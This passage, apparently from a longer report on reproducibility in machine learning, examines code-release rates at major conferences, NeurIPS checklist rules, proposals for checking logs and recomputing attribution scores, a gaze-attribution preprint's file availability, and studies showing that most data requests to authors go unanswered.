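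The share of papers with training code fell at every conference, by about 11 points at ICCV and NeurIPS and by less than one at ICML. The share with test code did not fall as much at CVPR, ICLR and ICML, so more teams there seem to be releasing code to run their model but not to train it. An outsider can then explain the released model if its weights are available, but can't retrain it with new seeds to see whether the explanation changes. Only 16% to 26% of papers came with weights.

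The NeurIPS figures for 2025 need caution because either NeurIPS authors changed their habits abruptly or the count contains a mistake. The tables list 1,927 repositories with training code, 2,079 with test code and 2,608 with at least one of the two, so 1,210 had only one, compared with 318 a year earlier. If the two kinds of code had overlapped as much as at ICLR, the total would have been about 2,230, or 42% of papers, and NeurIPS would have had the largest fall of all.

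### How far to trust the count

Hicsonmez and colleagues adjusted their instructions to the model until its answers matched a human's on 100 papers from the latest conferences. Because they tuned the instructions on those papers, the match doesn't show how accurate the model is on others. Even if the model made no errors on 100 new papers, its error rate could still be as high as 3%, which is larger than the changes at four of the five conferences. The researchers say the remaining errors were marginal and the model slightly overcounted papers with code or weights. They give no error bars, since these would require people to check a much larger sample. Errors that stay the same from year to year would mostly cancel in a comparison, but the sample included no older papers to check this against.

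Timing could also explain part of the decline. The team collected citation counts in January 2026. If it downloaded the repositories at about the same time, authors at the last conferences of 2025 had only weeks or months to post their code, while those from 2023 had years. Some of the missing code may still be posted, though not all of it will be. Hicsonmez and colleagues note that it is easy to find repositories that have promised "code coming soon" for over a year.

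The model sorted papers into ten topics, none of which was explainability, so none of these shares describes explainable AI specifically. The closest topic was "Trustworthy, Fair and Robust Machine Learning", which also covers much unrelated work.

The earlier *Paper2Code* (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reported that on average only 19.5% of papers at three leading machine learning conferences in 2024 (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) came with code. The newer tables give 49% for the same conferences. Hicsonmez and colleagues say the earlier team searched only the abstracts.

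A search of abstracts can miss code that a paper links to elsewhere. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues, 2025) links to its code at the end of the abstract, where such a search would find it. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) has its link in the discussion section, so the same search would record the paper as having no code.

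### What NeurIPS asks of authors

About half of the papers come without code because the large conferences allow it. NeurIPS (2026) encourages authors to submit code with their papers but doesn't require it. It does require a completed checklist and rejects papers without one before review. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "n/a" and can add a short justification. The table shows the questions most relevant to reproducibility, as NeurIPS worded them in April 2026.

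| Subject | What authors should provide | What is also acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | "Some reasonable avenue" for others to reproduce or verify the results | A full description of the method, or access to a model that only registered users can reach |
| Code and data | Files for the main results, with the exact command and software environment | "No", for example because the code is proprietary |
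| Settings | Data splits, training settings and how the team chose them | Details in an appendix or in the code |
| Error bars | The source of variation they capture, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error | "No" with a reason, such as the cost of more runs |
| Computing resources | Hardware and running time for each experiment, and whether unreported or failed experiments used more | An estimate of the total |

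Reviewers cannot reject a paper just for lacking code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark. Answering "no" on the checklist is generally not grounds for rejection either.

NeurIPS doesn't ask for the random seed in its checklist. In the 2022 version, it asked about error bars "with respect to the random seed after running experiments multiple times". The current question mentions initial weights and random draws only as examples of what error bars might capture. A team can therefore truthfully answer "yes" after training one network and calculating error bars over the test photographs, but those bars wouldn't show how much the heatmaps depend on the seed. Separate questions about variation between test cases, between runs of the explanation method and between trained models would be more useful for explanation papers.

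The question about failed experiments could help reviewers detect when authors have selected favourable seeds. If a paper reports one training run but its authors disclose that the project used the computing time of 20, a reviewer has reason to ask about the other 19. But the authors don't have to say what those runs found.

Authors fill in the checklist themselves, and they can answer "yes" even when some of their data isn't public. Zhou and colleagues answered "yes" to the question about open access to data and code, although one of their experiments uses clinical notes that privacy law prevents them from publishing. They say so in the justification and explain how to apply for the notes, but someone who counted only the "yes" answers would overestimate how much is public.

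Code normally goes into a separate file of supplementary material, which NeurIPS doesn't require reviewers to read. The file can be up to 100 megabytes. Most programs fit, but the raw edge scores from a circuit search in GPT-2 small, at about 130 megabytes, would be too big. For large datasets, NeurIPS lets authors supply an anonymous link instead.

### Conferences and journals with other rules

ICML goes slightly further, stating in its 2026 instructions that reproducibility and easy availability of code "will be taken into account in the decision-making process" (ICML, 2026). But Hicsonmez and colleagues point out that ICML lets reviewers decide whether to look at the supplementary material. ICLR invites authors to add an optional reproducibility statement that tells readers where to find the code, proofs and data processing steps. IJCAI, a general AI conference, expects results to be reproducible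 in principle, meaning that a paper must describe an algorithm well enough for others to write their own version, even when the original program is private.

Hicsonmez and colleagues report that the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (JAIR) uses a reproducibility checklist and structured abstracts, and gives badges to papers with public code or data or an independent reproduction. It also publishes reports by teams that have re-implemented and tested an earlier JAIR paper. The badges encourage authors to share their code, but authors who keep it private can still publish.

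A few venues require code, including the database conference VLDB and the journal Image Processing On Line, which publishes each paper together with its code. The security conference ASIACCS also asks for code, but it accepts a valid reason for leaving it out and had no process for evaluating the code in 2026. ICSE, a software engineering conference, asks for a data availability section in every paper, even if the section only explains why nothing is available. This section takes a few sentences to write and saves readers from searching the whole paper for a link.

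In 2026, NeurIPS also made more room for people who check other teams' work by turning a long-running reproducibility challenge into an official conference track. In *MLRC 2026* (2026), NeurIPS promises that careful failures to reproduce a result count as much as confirmations, which could help with work like the Amsterdam team's study of LICO. Even in this track, the organisers only "strongly recommend" that authors share their code (NeurIPS, 2026).

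### Checking logs and recomputing scores

Hicsonmez and colleagues assume that conferences won't require authors to release code soon. They propose that reviewers check two things authors can usually supply without releasing their code.

The first is the log of each main experiment. Most teams already use software that records the error, learning rate and test score throughout training. Authors would submit these logs with the paper, along with the dataset and model sizes, and a reviewer would check them against the text. For example, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs, so training for 90 epochs in batches of 100 should take 45,000 steps. If the log shows 54,000, the team may have trained on the test photographs as well. A log can also show that the reported score was a chance peak in a run whose scores never stabilized. CVPR introduced optional uploads of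 such logs in 2026, but uses them to study how much computing power papers need.

The second check covers the final score. Authors would submit the model's outputs, the correct answers and the program that turns them into a score, preferably in an online notebook that runs without installation. One reviewer would read the program, run it and compare the result with the paper. The conference would then publish a rating of the logs and of the scores next to the paper, with "unavailable" as the default. Teams with private data or very large output files could ask for an exemption.

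To estimate the extra work, the researchers asked five experienced reviewers to check two example scripts. The short one, which uses only standard libraries, took about 5 minutes on average. The longer one, which contains its own version of a score, took between 45 minutes and an hour. If one reviewer checked each paper's script, a typical NeurIPS reviewer would check about one paper a year.

The estimate of reviewing time is rough because it comes from five people and two scripts. The researchers report only how long the reviewers took, so a useful follow-up would hide errors in the scripts and count how many the reviewers notice. The longer time is probably the better guide for explanation papers, because their authors often write their own scoring code.

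Both checks rely on files that the authors produce. An author who invents the outputs can invent a matching log, and Hicsonmez and colleagues admit that AI tools make this easy. The outputs can also be real but misleading, if the model was trained on the test data or the program looks up each answer by the test photograph's file name. The recomputed score will then match the paper but is little evidence of performance on new data. The log might reveal training on test data, but only if the authors honestly recorded the data they used.

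The proposal is better suited to finding mistakes. A reviewer who recomputes the score will notice a wrong number in a table or a test set with the hard cases removed. Authors may also find such errors themselves while preparing the files. Anyone caught submitting forged logs would find it hard to claim that it was an accident.

### Which files a deletion score needs

The deletion score that Fletcher and colleagues used for LICO shows what the second check would involve for an attribution benchmark. The program removes the highest-scoring pixels in steps and records the probability of the class after each one. If $p_k$ is the probability after $k$ of $K$ equal steps, the score is the area under the curve:

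$$\text{deletion score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 as the program removes a quarter of the pixels at a time. The area is then $(0.7+0.35+0.15+0.05)/4 \approx 0.31$. A lower score is better because it means the highlighted pixels mattered to the network.

For an ordinary accuracy score, a reviewer needs only the model's predictions and the correct labels. A deletion score has no such list of correct answers, since the network itself has to respond to each altered photograph. How much a reviewer can check depends on which files the authors supply:

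| Files | What a reviewer can check | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities after every step | The area and the average over photographs | The program may have removed the wrong pixels |
| Also the photographs, heatmaps and removal program | Which pixels disappear at each step, and what replaces them | The probabilities may not come from the network described |
| Also the classifier's weights and image preparation code | The whole deletion score | The heatmaps may not come from the method described |
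| Also the explanation program, its settings and seed | The heatmaps themselves | The team may have tuned the method on the test photographs |

A team that followed the proposal in its simplest form would probably submit the first row. For 1,000 photographs and 100 steps, that is about 100,000 numbers, from which a reviewer could recompute the average in seconds. But the mistakes worth looking for happen before these numbers are calculated. For instance, replacing pixels with black can give a different score from replacing them with a blur, and the paper may describe one method while the code uses the other.

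A full recalculation therefore needs the classifier. Hicsonmez and colleagues let the evaluation files include a trained model when the score depends on one. If the paper explains a public network, the authors can name the exact version of its weights instead. The reviewer's computer then classifies about 100,000 altered photographs, which should take minutes on a GPU. If the classifier is private, a reviewer can't go beyond the second row.

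A full-size heatmap for a standard ImageNet photograph has 224 × 224 scores, so 1,000 heatmaps saved as 32-bit numbers take up about 200 megabytes, twice the limit for a NeurIPS submission. Saving each score as one of 256 brightness levels would reduce this to 50 megabytes, but many of the 50,176 pixels would then share a level, and the program could no longer determine which of them to remove first. Authors should save the full scores or the order of removal, and link to the files if they are too large to submit.

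An author who released the first three sets of files could still cheat by searching for the order of pixels that makes the probability fall fastest and presenting that order as a heatmap. The deletion score would be excellent and reproducible. A reviewer could detect this only with the explanation program in the fourth row, by using it to regenerate a few heatmaps chosen at random. Tuning on the test photographs is harder to detect. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the number of superpixels had a large effect on LIME's average insertion score, so a team could try several values and report the best, raising its score substantially without leaving any trace in the files.

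### The case against compulsory code

Conferences have a reason to require code, since the explanation program is the only safeguard against some of these problems. The most practical objection is that reviewers don't have time to read it. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that, of 74 submissions whose reviews they oversaw for recent vision conferences, 16 included code. Of the 48 reviews those 16 received, two mentioned the code, and both only welcomed the effort. Requiring code would not by itself make accepted papers more reliable if reviewers don't read it.

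This is a good argument against making reviewers responsible for code, but a weaker one against requiring its release. Outsiders with a particular interest in LICO found the mismatch in its loss after publication, when they had time to look. AI agents may also take over some of the checking. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited volunteers to use coding agents to test ICML papers claim by claim and publish what they tried. People still need to confirm any serious accusation, because the judge that checks the results is automated.

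Companies object that their code may contain trade secrets or depend on internal systems, and that releasing it helps competitors. Hicsonmez and colleagues reply that secrecy gains a company only a little time if the paper has enough detail for others to rebuild the method, and that the paper has little scientific value if it doesn't. The second point is too strong, because outsiders can sometimes test a claim about a released model without its training code, and some papers contain a useful idea even when their numbers can't be checked. Privacy is a more serious obstacle than trade secrets, since a hospital can't publish patient records to satisfy a conference. A strict rule could also lead companies to publish on their own websites without peer review.

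Exemptions could address much of this objection, but a generous exemption comes close to what NeurIPS does already. The practical difference is that an author who now releases no code by default would have to give a reason, and readers could judge whether it is convincing. They would probably not accept that a team needs time to tidy its program, especially now that coding assistants can do much of the tidying. Making sure that the program installs and still gives the published results takes longer.

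Chris Drummond objects to the aim itself, arguing in a 2009 workshop paper that rerunning someone's program is not the same as confirming their finding with a different experiment. He called the rerun "replicability" and the independent confirmation "reproducibility", roughly the reverse of ACM's current usage. In later work, which Hicsonmez and colleagues summarise, he adds that requiring code release is unnecessary, that it would make the acceptance of papers depend only on narrow technical criteria, and that misconduct does little harm in practice.

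Some evidence supports him. Edward Raff tried to re-implement 255 papers without looking at the original code and succeeded with 63.5% of them, counting a paper as a success if at least three-quarters of its claims held. Clear writing and informative pseudocode were the best predictors of success, and the rate rose to 85% when the original authors helped. A conference that concentrated on code might neglect the written description, which matters more to a team building its own version. Grad-CAM's error on the dead strip also supports him, because every rerun repeats it.

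But Raff still failed to reproduce more than a third of the papers, and Gundersen and colleagues had far more success with papers that shared code. Code is also useful for more than reruns. With the original program, an auditor can much more easily change the seed, the background data or the replacement scheme, which comes closer to the different experiments that Drummond wants.

He also overlooks how benchmarks work when he claims that misconduct does little harm. Hicsonmez and colleagues worry about papers that report record scores but release no code. Reviewers may expect every later method to beat the record, so they can reject honest teams' papers for falling short of a score that nobody can check. In response, some researchers refuse to compare their work with any paper that lacks code. The milder proposal is to let authors list such results separately in their tables. This would suit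 attribution benchmarks well and needs no new conference rule.

In the five-conference study, papers with code received more than twice as many citations on average as papers without it. Releasing code may not be the cause, because stronger teams may both share more and be cited more. About half of authors still don't share their code when doing so is voluntary.

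## An attribution paper that offers part of its results on request

Authors can also publish some of their files and offer others on request. In their November 2026 preprint, *Attribution Through the Decoder*, Bin Zaqy and Bent promise to release their code and summary results, offer their trained networks and more detailed results on request, and withhold some material. They explain unusually precisely which calculations need which files, so readers can work out which calculations they can't repeat with the public files alone.

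### Explaining a predicted direction

Some networks predict a direction, such as where a person is looking. The network produces raw coordinates, and a fixed final step called a decoder turns them into a direction, often by dividing them by their length. If the raw output is (3, 4), its length is 5 and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose changing one pixel moves the output to (3.6, 4.8). The direction stays the same, so this pixel had no effect on the prediction. Changing another pixel moves the output to (2.2, 4.6), which turns the prediction by 11 degrees.

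A common way to explain such a network is to attribute the sum of its coordinates. The first pixel raises the sum by 1.4 and the second lowers it by 0.2, so the first gets the larger score even though it has no effect on the direction. Bin Zaqy and Bent instead calculate how each part of the image changes the direction. They tested this on synthetic images whose right half could not affect the predicted direction. Grad-CAM applied to the raw coordinates put up to 72% of its attribution on that half, while their version put almost none there.

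Nobody knows the correct heatmap for real photographs, so Bin Zaqy and Bent use a version of the deletion score for them. They blacken the 10% of pixels with the strongest attributions, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and record how many degrees the predicted direction moves rather than a class probability. This gives a deletion curve, and a higher curve is better. On photographs of one person's eyes, blackening 10% of the pixels moved the predicted gaze by an average of 6.50° with the new version of Grad-CAM and 4.52° with the ordinary one, over five training seeds.

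### Which files are public

Besides the gaze network, Bin Zaqy and Bent trained networks to predict an object's pose (how it is rotated) and the time of day a plant was photographed, which they treat as a direction on a 24-hour clock. The gaze and pose photographs come from existing research datasets, MPIIGaze and PASCAL3D+, but an institution holds the plant photographs.

| Files | Status | What readers need them for | What readers can do without them |
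|---|---|---|---|
| Code, settings and generators for the synthetic images | Promised publicly | Rerunning the original program | Write their own version from the description |
| Aggregated result files | Promised publicly | Repeating the tests across seeds and redrawing the graphs | Check some tests from the printed averages and standard deviations |
| Trained networks | On request | Recomputing the deletion curves of the published networks | Train new gaze and pose networks, normally with different weights |
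| Gaze and pose scores for each photograph, five seeds each | On request | Resampling the photographs or finding those that drive a result | Repeat the tests across seeds |
| Plant photographs | Not available | Recomputing any plant result from the start | Apply the promised preparation code to other plant photographs |
| Plant scores for each photograph | Not available | Calculating the uncertainty of the plant comparisons | Read the published averages |

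The material in the first two rows has been promised but not yet released. In the preprint's first version, dated November 18, 2026, a note in place of the repository link says the authors removed it for double-blind review, in which reviewers don't know who wrote a paper. But the preprint names both authors, so omitting the link there does little to conceal their identities. Until a later version links to a working repository, readers should treat all the code and result files as unavailable.

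If the release goes ahead, the synthetic experiments will be the easiest part to check, because the generators need no outside data, the networks are small, and the correct answer is known. The 72% comes from only 30 test images, which Bin Zaqy and Bent chose to save computing time on slower methods. An outsider could generate 500 more and check whether the result stays close to 72%.

The trained networks are most needed for checking a result that is less favourable to the new method. Bin Zaqy and Bent compared their new version of Grad-CAM with occlusion, which slides a black patch over the photograph and records how far the prediction moves. Averaged over the whole deletion curve, the better of two occlusion variants moved the gaze prediction by 11.02°, against 9.46° for the new version of Grad-CAM. They ran this comparison on a single early network trained without a fixed seed, so outsiders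 can't recreate that network even with the code and the same type of computer, and would have to ask for it.

### Seed tests and photograph tests

The files available on request would let readers repeat a bootstrap over photographs. For each photograph, a program averages the difference between the two heatmap methods over the five seeds. It then draws 2,996 photographs from the original 2,996, with replacement, and calculates their average difference. It repeats this draw 20,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form an interval. This interval shows how much the result depends on the choice of photographs, with the five trained networks held constant.

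The test across seeds treats each trained network as one observation. At 10% deletion, the average advantage of the new method is 1.97° and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.47°. With five seeds, the 95% interval is

$$1.97 \pm 2.776 \times \frac{0.47}{\sqrt{5}} = 1.97 \pm 0.58$$

where 2.776 is the standard multiplier for five observations. Readers can already do this calculation from the numbers in the preprint. The next table compares the two kinds of interval.

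| Pixels blackened | Average advantage | 95% interval across seeds | 95% interval across photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.97° | 1.39° to 2.55° | 1.88° to 2.07° |
| 50% | 1.43° | 0.50° to 2.36° | 1.31° to 1.55° |
| 80% | −0.48° | −1.65° to 0.69° | −0.53° to −0.42° |

At 80%, the photographs alone seem to show that the ordinary method is better, but the comparison across seeds is inconclusive. For a pose network with 50 layers, the bootstrap instead favours the new method, with an average advantage between 7.22° and 7.86°, but one of the five seeds favoured the ordinary method and the test across seeds was again inconclusive. Bin Zaqy and Bent therefore rely on the seed tests. For their main gaze result, the public files would cover variation between seeds, which is the more important source of uncertainty.

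Access to the scores for each photograph would still be useful. The pose dataset can include several objects cut from the same photograph, and their results may be related. The bootstrap treats these objects as independent, which may make its interval too narrow. An outsider with the scores could resample whole photographs instead. The scores would also help explain why the new method gains most on certain poses. Those poses are harder for the network, and averages can't separate the effect of pose from the effect of difficulty.

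The uncertainty in the plant results is harder to assess. Most of the plant comparisons use one trained network per design, so readers can't tell how much the results vary between seeds. Without scores for each photograph, they also can't calculate the uncertainty from the choice of photographs. Bin Zaqy and Bent don't say whether they are withholding these scores or never saved them.

### One seed and a late margin

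Bin Zaqy and Bent disclose that their attribution results use a single seed unless they state otherwise. The main gaze and pose comparisons use five seeds, but many of the others use one. Their gaze results show the risk of relying on one seed. On the first gaze network, the new method improved the average over the whole deletion curve by 23%. When they trained five more networks, the improvement was smaller in every case, ranging from 5.2% to 22.5%.

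Bin Zaqy and Bent also admit to choosing an equivalence margin after seeing the data. An equivalence test treats two results as practically equal if the interval for their difference fits inside a margin, which researchers should set in advance. They used one to compare three ways of training the plant network, with ten seeds for each. The 90% intervals for the differences in error all fit inside a margin of 0.02 hours (72 seconds) on either side of zero. The furthest endpoint was 0.0198 hours (about 71 seconds), so a slightly stricter margin would have changed the conclusion. They therefore call the finding exploratory.

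This disclosure is useful because readers can compare the printed intervals with their own margin. It is harder to check what Bin Zaqy and Bent planned in advance. They recorded their plans as dated comments in a script they intend to release, and they acknowledge that this isn't an outside registration. Authors can edit such comments later, while a public registry would have fixed the date and wording before the experiments ran.

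### Reasons for keeping files back

Bin Zaqy and Bent explain that they can't redistribute the institution's plant photographs. This is a good reason, since researchers who use other people's data often have no right to publish it. Bin Zaqy and Bent give no reason for offering the trained networks and detailed scores only on request.

File size can't be the reason for offering the scores only on request. Two heatmap methods on one gaze and one pose network design, with five seeds and nine deletion levels, produce about 700,000 numbers, which fit into 3 megabytes. The trained networks are much larger. Five copies of the small 18-layer design need about 225 megabytes, and the full set is probably several gigabytes. That is too much for a typical code repository, but free research archives accept files of this size. Hosting costs would be a better reason to withhold thousands of hours of video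 or the internal activations of a large language model.

Privacy could justify some caution with the gaze networks. A trained network can retain traces of its training photographs, and attackers can sometimes determine whether a particular person was in the training data. Someone could also misuse a gaze network, for example to monitor employees without their consent. However, other gaze networks are already public, so withholding these would prevent little harm. For a medical model or a language model with dangerous abilities, both concerns may be serious enough to rule out public release.

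Companies may want to protect a network they sell, and academics may want to finish a second paper before others use their data. Some authors just want to know who is using their files, so they can warn users about errors or show a funder that the work was useful. A download form can collect names without making the authors approve each request.

### What readers lose

A reader who wants to cite the result must either trust the authors or ask for the detailed scores and wait for an answer. The offer is even less useful to reviewers, because in double-blind review they can't email the authors. They would have to send a request through the conference and get the results before the review is due. Other researchers may cite or build on the paper for months before anyone outside the team examines the detailed scores.

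The authors also decide who may test their work. They can turn down a critic, ask for the analysis plan first or send the files only to friendly colleagues. Most probably wouldn't do this deliberately, but the people with most to lose from a failed check shouldn't control whether it happens. When readers hear of no failed checks, they can't tell whether the results passed several checks or nobody obtained the files.

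Access also depends on the authors staying reachable. People change jobs, lose old email addresses and replace their computers. Studies in other sciences have found that many requests fail. Even authors who want to help may no longer know which of several similar files produced the published table.

### Withholding data and withholding results

Researchers often protect their results as strictly as the data behind them, although the risks are usually different. A gaze photograph can identify someone, but nobody could reconstruct a face from nine deletion scores, each of which is only the number of degrees a network's prediction moved after a program blackened part of the photograph. The plant scores contain no image either, so there is little reason to withhold them unless the institution's terms also cover numbers calculated from the photographs.

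Some results do reveal information about individuals. In a linear model, anyone who knows a feature's weight and average can work back from its Shapley value to the original value. Suppose a hospital's model gives age a weight of 0.02 per year and the average patient is 50. If a patient's Shapley value for age is 0.3, the patient's age is

$$50 + \frac{0.3}{0.02} = 65$$

A table of explanations with enough features could reproduce most of a patient's medical record. Removing names may not hide the patient's identity if the combination of age, postcode and diagnosis is unique.

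Detailed heatmaps can also reveal more than a summary score does. In Integrated Gradients, a pixel's attribution is its average gradient along the path from a reference image, multiplied by the difference between the pixel and that reference. If the reference is black and the background of a photograph has been blacked out, the background scores exactly zero and the heatmap shows the outline of whatever remains. In the plant study, about 90% of the pixels were black. This hardly matters for a plant, but the outline of a face or an unusual injury might identify a patient.

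Authors should therefore assess each kind of result separately. Accuracy and deletion scores for each photograph are usually safe to publish, but full heatmaps and Shapley values may need the same protection as the original records.

### Ways to give limited access

Several arrangements give outsiders more than an offer to answer emails without making everything public:

| Arrangement | What outsiders gain | What remains difficult |
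|---|---|---|
| Controlled-access repository | Files under published rules, through someone other than the authors | Delays, and applicants who don't qualify |
| Embargoed deposit with a permanent identifier | Access from a set date, at an address that should keep working | Checking the work before that date |
| Reviewer-only access | A check before publication | Later readers get nothing |
| Published checksums | Confirmation that a file received later hasn't changed | Getting the file, or knowing that it was correct |
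| Synthetic data | A way to test that the program runs | Reproducing results from the real data |

PhysioNet, a collection of medical data and machine learning models run by an MIT laboratory, is an example of the first arrangement. Most of its resources are open to everyone. For the most closely controlled datasets, the PhysioNet agreement requires applicants to complete training in privacy law and the protection of research subjects, state the general purpose of their work, and use the data only for lawful scientific research. If they publish their results, they must also put their code in a repository open to other researchers. A separate agreement for PhysioNet's restricted data forbids users to share their access and requires them to report anything that might identify a person.

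The repository also keeps the files stable. Editors review each deposit and aim to send a first decision within six weeks. Authors can't change the files after publication and have to publish a new version instead, according to PhysioNet's instructions. Its download tool checks every file against a published checksum, according to PhysioNet's *Latest News*. Someone who gets access years later can therefore confirm they have the same data as the original team.

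Controlled access can still exclude qualified people. The US National Institutes of Health took comments until March 2026 on a draft policy for controlled-access repositories and has published them (NIH, 2026). According to a summary by CITI Program, a research training provider, the draft would require repositories to verify applicants' identities, review every request and limit sharing with institutions in "countries of concern". A simple registration form wouldn't count as controlled access. NIH had already announced in April 2025 that institutions in those countries could no longer use its controlled-access data. A researcher there may be unable to check a result, even with a good reason to request the data.

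The other arrangements suit narrower problems. An embargo gives authors time to finish a second paper, but the files are already in the archive and become public on the chosen date even if the authors have moved on. Reviewer-only access works for files that a company will show under a confidentiality agreement. Synthetic data can replace patient records for testing a program, although a generator trained on real patients may copy some of their details. The decoder study uses synthetic images to run an experiment with a known answer, not to imitate private data.

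Checksums, which work like the hashes of network weights, take almost no effort or space to publish. A common type is 64 characters long, so Bin Zaqy and Bent could have printed one in the preprint for each file of detailed scores. Anyone who received a file in 2028 could then check that it was the version from 2026. This would also work for any plant scores that exist, even if they couldn't be released until the institution changed its terms.

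Bin Zaqy and Bent could solve most of the problem by publishing the gaze and pose scores with the aggregated files and putting the trained networks in a public archive, if the datasets' licences allow it. For the plant photographs, the institution could accept applications itself or run an outsider's program on its own computers and return only the scores.

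## What happens when researchers request data

Bin Zaqy and Bent's offer to send trained networks and detailed scores is too recent for anyone to know how well it works. Researchers in medicine, psychology and software engineering have tested similar offers by writing to authors, and most of their requests produced nothing. None of these researchers studied explainable AI, so their percentages don't apply to it directly. But they also recorded why requests fail, and many of the reasons have little to do with the field.

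### Promises in medicine and at the Max Planck Society

Many journals require a data availability statement, which tells readers where to find the data. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, collected 3,556 biomedical articles. In 1,792 of them, the authors said they would share their data, so the team asked them for it. Only 14% replied, and 6.8% provided data. About half of those who replied provided data, so the main problem was that most authors didn't reply.

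*Handling Open Research Data within the Max Planck Society* (Boosen, Franke and colleagues, 2024) cites this result and adds a smaller test. The team works for the digital library of the society, a large German research organisation, and examined a sample of the society's publications from 2020. Eighty-four of these offered data on request. The team wrote to the corresponding authors and obtained data for about 20% of the 84 publications. About 8% of the authors had email addresses that no longer worked, and about half never answered. The remaining fifth or so must have replied without providing the data.

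The 20% comes from only 84 publications and could be off by several points (the 95% interval is about 13% to 30%), but it is clearly higher than the 6.8% in medicine.

### Willing authors who sent nothing

*Data is not available upon request* (Hussey, 2025) grew out of an earlier test of the reliability of a computer task that psychologists use to measure automatic associations. Hussey had combined results from two research groups, and reviewers doubted that the groups were typical. When he asked other groups for their data, many didn't reply or declined. He then made a study of such requests, asking for data for 52 articles from 2018 to 2022 that had used the task. He contacted at least two authors per article and stopped counting responses after 60 days.

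He received replies about 43 articles (83%). For 22, the authors were willing and able to share their data, but he got data for only 14 (27%), and two of those datasets were already online. Some authors agreed and then stopped answering. Others raised legal or ethical objections, or wanted to use a university platform that didn't exist yet.

Promising data on request made no visible difference to whether authors shared it. They shared data for three of the 18 articles that offered it on request (17%) and eight of the 31 without any statement (26%). These numbers are too small to show that promises reduce sharing, and a moderate benefit is also possible, since the 95% interval for the 17% runs from 4% to 41%. However, sharing did not increase as the proportion of articles with a data availability statement rose from none in 2018 to all in 2022.

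Making data sharing a condition of publication seems to work better. Hussey cites a study by Tom Hardwicke and colleagues of the psychology journal *Cognition*. After the journal made open data compulsory, the share of articles with data rose from 22% to 62%. Some of the increase may reflect a general trend towards openness, and more than a third of articles still came without data.

The replies Hussey received show that authors can fail to share data as promised without intending to. Some had retired, left academia or gone on maternity leave. One had recently wiped a laptop that held the data for several studies. Sixteen told Hussey to ask a colleague, but almost none could supply a working address for that colleague. One author named in an article as the contact for its data had never had the data.

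Four authors who had published a promise to share their data said they couldn't for ethical reasons. Hussey offered to keep the data private and sign an agreement. Three of them then either told him the data were lost or stopped replying.

In some cases he negotiated with the university's data manager instead, and three of these negotiations were unfinished after eight months. The proposed terms would have required signatures from the presidents of both universities and limited him to repeating exactly the analyses in the original articles. Such a limit would make it impossible to audit an explanation, because an auditor needs to change the analysis.

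### Recovering datasets and programs

In *Requirements Quality Research Artifacts*, Frattini, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) tried harder than most to get a reply. They study how to find flaws in requirements, the documents that describe what software should do. An earlier review of their field had listed 57 datasets and 36 programs, most of which were no longer available or never had been.

In November 2022, the team wrote to the 35 authors responsible, offered help with putting the files in a public archive, and sent two reminders. It also contacted co-authors of those who hadn't answered. After 70 days, 19 authors had replied. The team then presented its results at a workshop, where experienced researchers offered to contact the remaining authors through people they knew. They also identified five more authors who owned some of the files. By the end of June 2023, 30 of 40 authors had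 replied and 21 had completed the request.

Frattini and colleagues used "completed" both when an author delivered files and when an author explained why the files couldn't be recovered or released. The team newly obtained eight datasets and five programs. Authors confirmed that they couldn't supply or improve another 30 datasets, because 19 were lost and 11 were confidential. One program disappeared during the project, when a website went offline after the program's authors had changed jobs.

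A reply took 23.8 days on average, and completing the request took another 29 days. The table compares the four studies.

| Who asked | Request | Replies | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak | Data for 1,792 biomedical articles | 14% | 6.8% |
| Boosen and colleagues | Data for 84 publications from 2020 | about 42% | about 20% |
| Hussey | Data for 52 psychology articles | 83% | 27% |
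| Frattini and colleagues | 50 unavailable datasets and 29 unavailable programs | 75% of authors | 16% of the datasets, 17% of the programs |

The first two rows show whether authors kept a published promise to share. In the third row, only 18 articles included such a promise. In the fourth, authors had described only one program as available on request, so that row mostly shows what happens when someone asks for files that nobody had offered.

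### Why the rates differ

Hussey cites a review by Daniel Hamilton and colleagues, who found success rates for data requests from 0% to 37% in 13 earlier studies. They didn't calculate an average because the studies used such different methods. Differences in the rates can come from the authors, the files, or how the researchers asked for data and counted successes.

Fields differ in their data-sharing habits and in the kinds of data they use. Leho Tedersoo and colleagues requested data in many sciences and received it unusually often. Hussey reanalysed their figures and reported that authors the team didn't know shared data for 40% of 272 articles. Medical researchers have more reason to be careful, because their data describe patients. A consent form may allow only the original team to use the data, and researchers usually can't change its terms later without contacting every participant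 again. Authors bound by such a form should never have promised to share the data.

Files also disappear with time. Timothy Vines and colleagues found that the odds that a dataset still exists fall by 17% with each year of an article's age. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. If a dataset has an 80% chance of existing, the odds are 4. Ten years later they are

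$$4 \times 0.83^{10} \approx 0.62$$

which corresponds to a 38% chance. Hussey saw no such decline, but his articles were at most five years old and there were few of them. Frattini and colleagues were looking for files from as far back as 1997.

Following up with authors brings more replies. The share who answered Frattini and colleagues rose from 54% to 75% in the second round. Following up has less effect on how many datasets researchers receive, since a reminder can't bring back lost data. Data can also take weeks to arrive. Among the authors who eventually shared their data with Tedersoo and colleagues, half did so within 15 days, 90% within 34 days and 97% within 59.

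The purpose of a request may matter too. Frattini and colleagues offered to help authors make their work more visible, which most people would welcome. Hussey had published criticism of research that used the task he was studying, and he suspects this made some authors reluctant. He also knew many of them personally, which may have helped. Someone who writes to check a paper for errors might have less success than either, but none of these studies tested that.

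Finally, the researchers counted success differently. Frattini and colleagues' success rate is 53% counting completed requests, 75% counting replies, and 16% counting newly recovered datasets. Gabelica and colleagues' rate rises from 6.8% to almost 50% if the denominator includes only authors who replied. For someone who needs the data, the useful figure is the number of usable datasets divided by the number of requests, including requests to addresses that no longer work.

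### An audit that needs ten datasets

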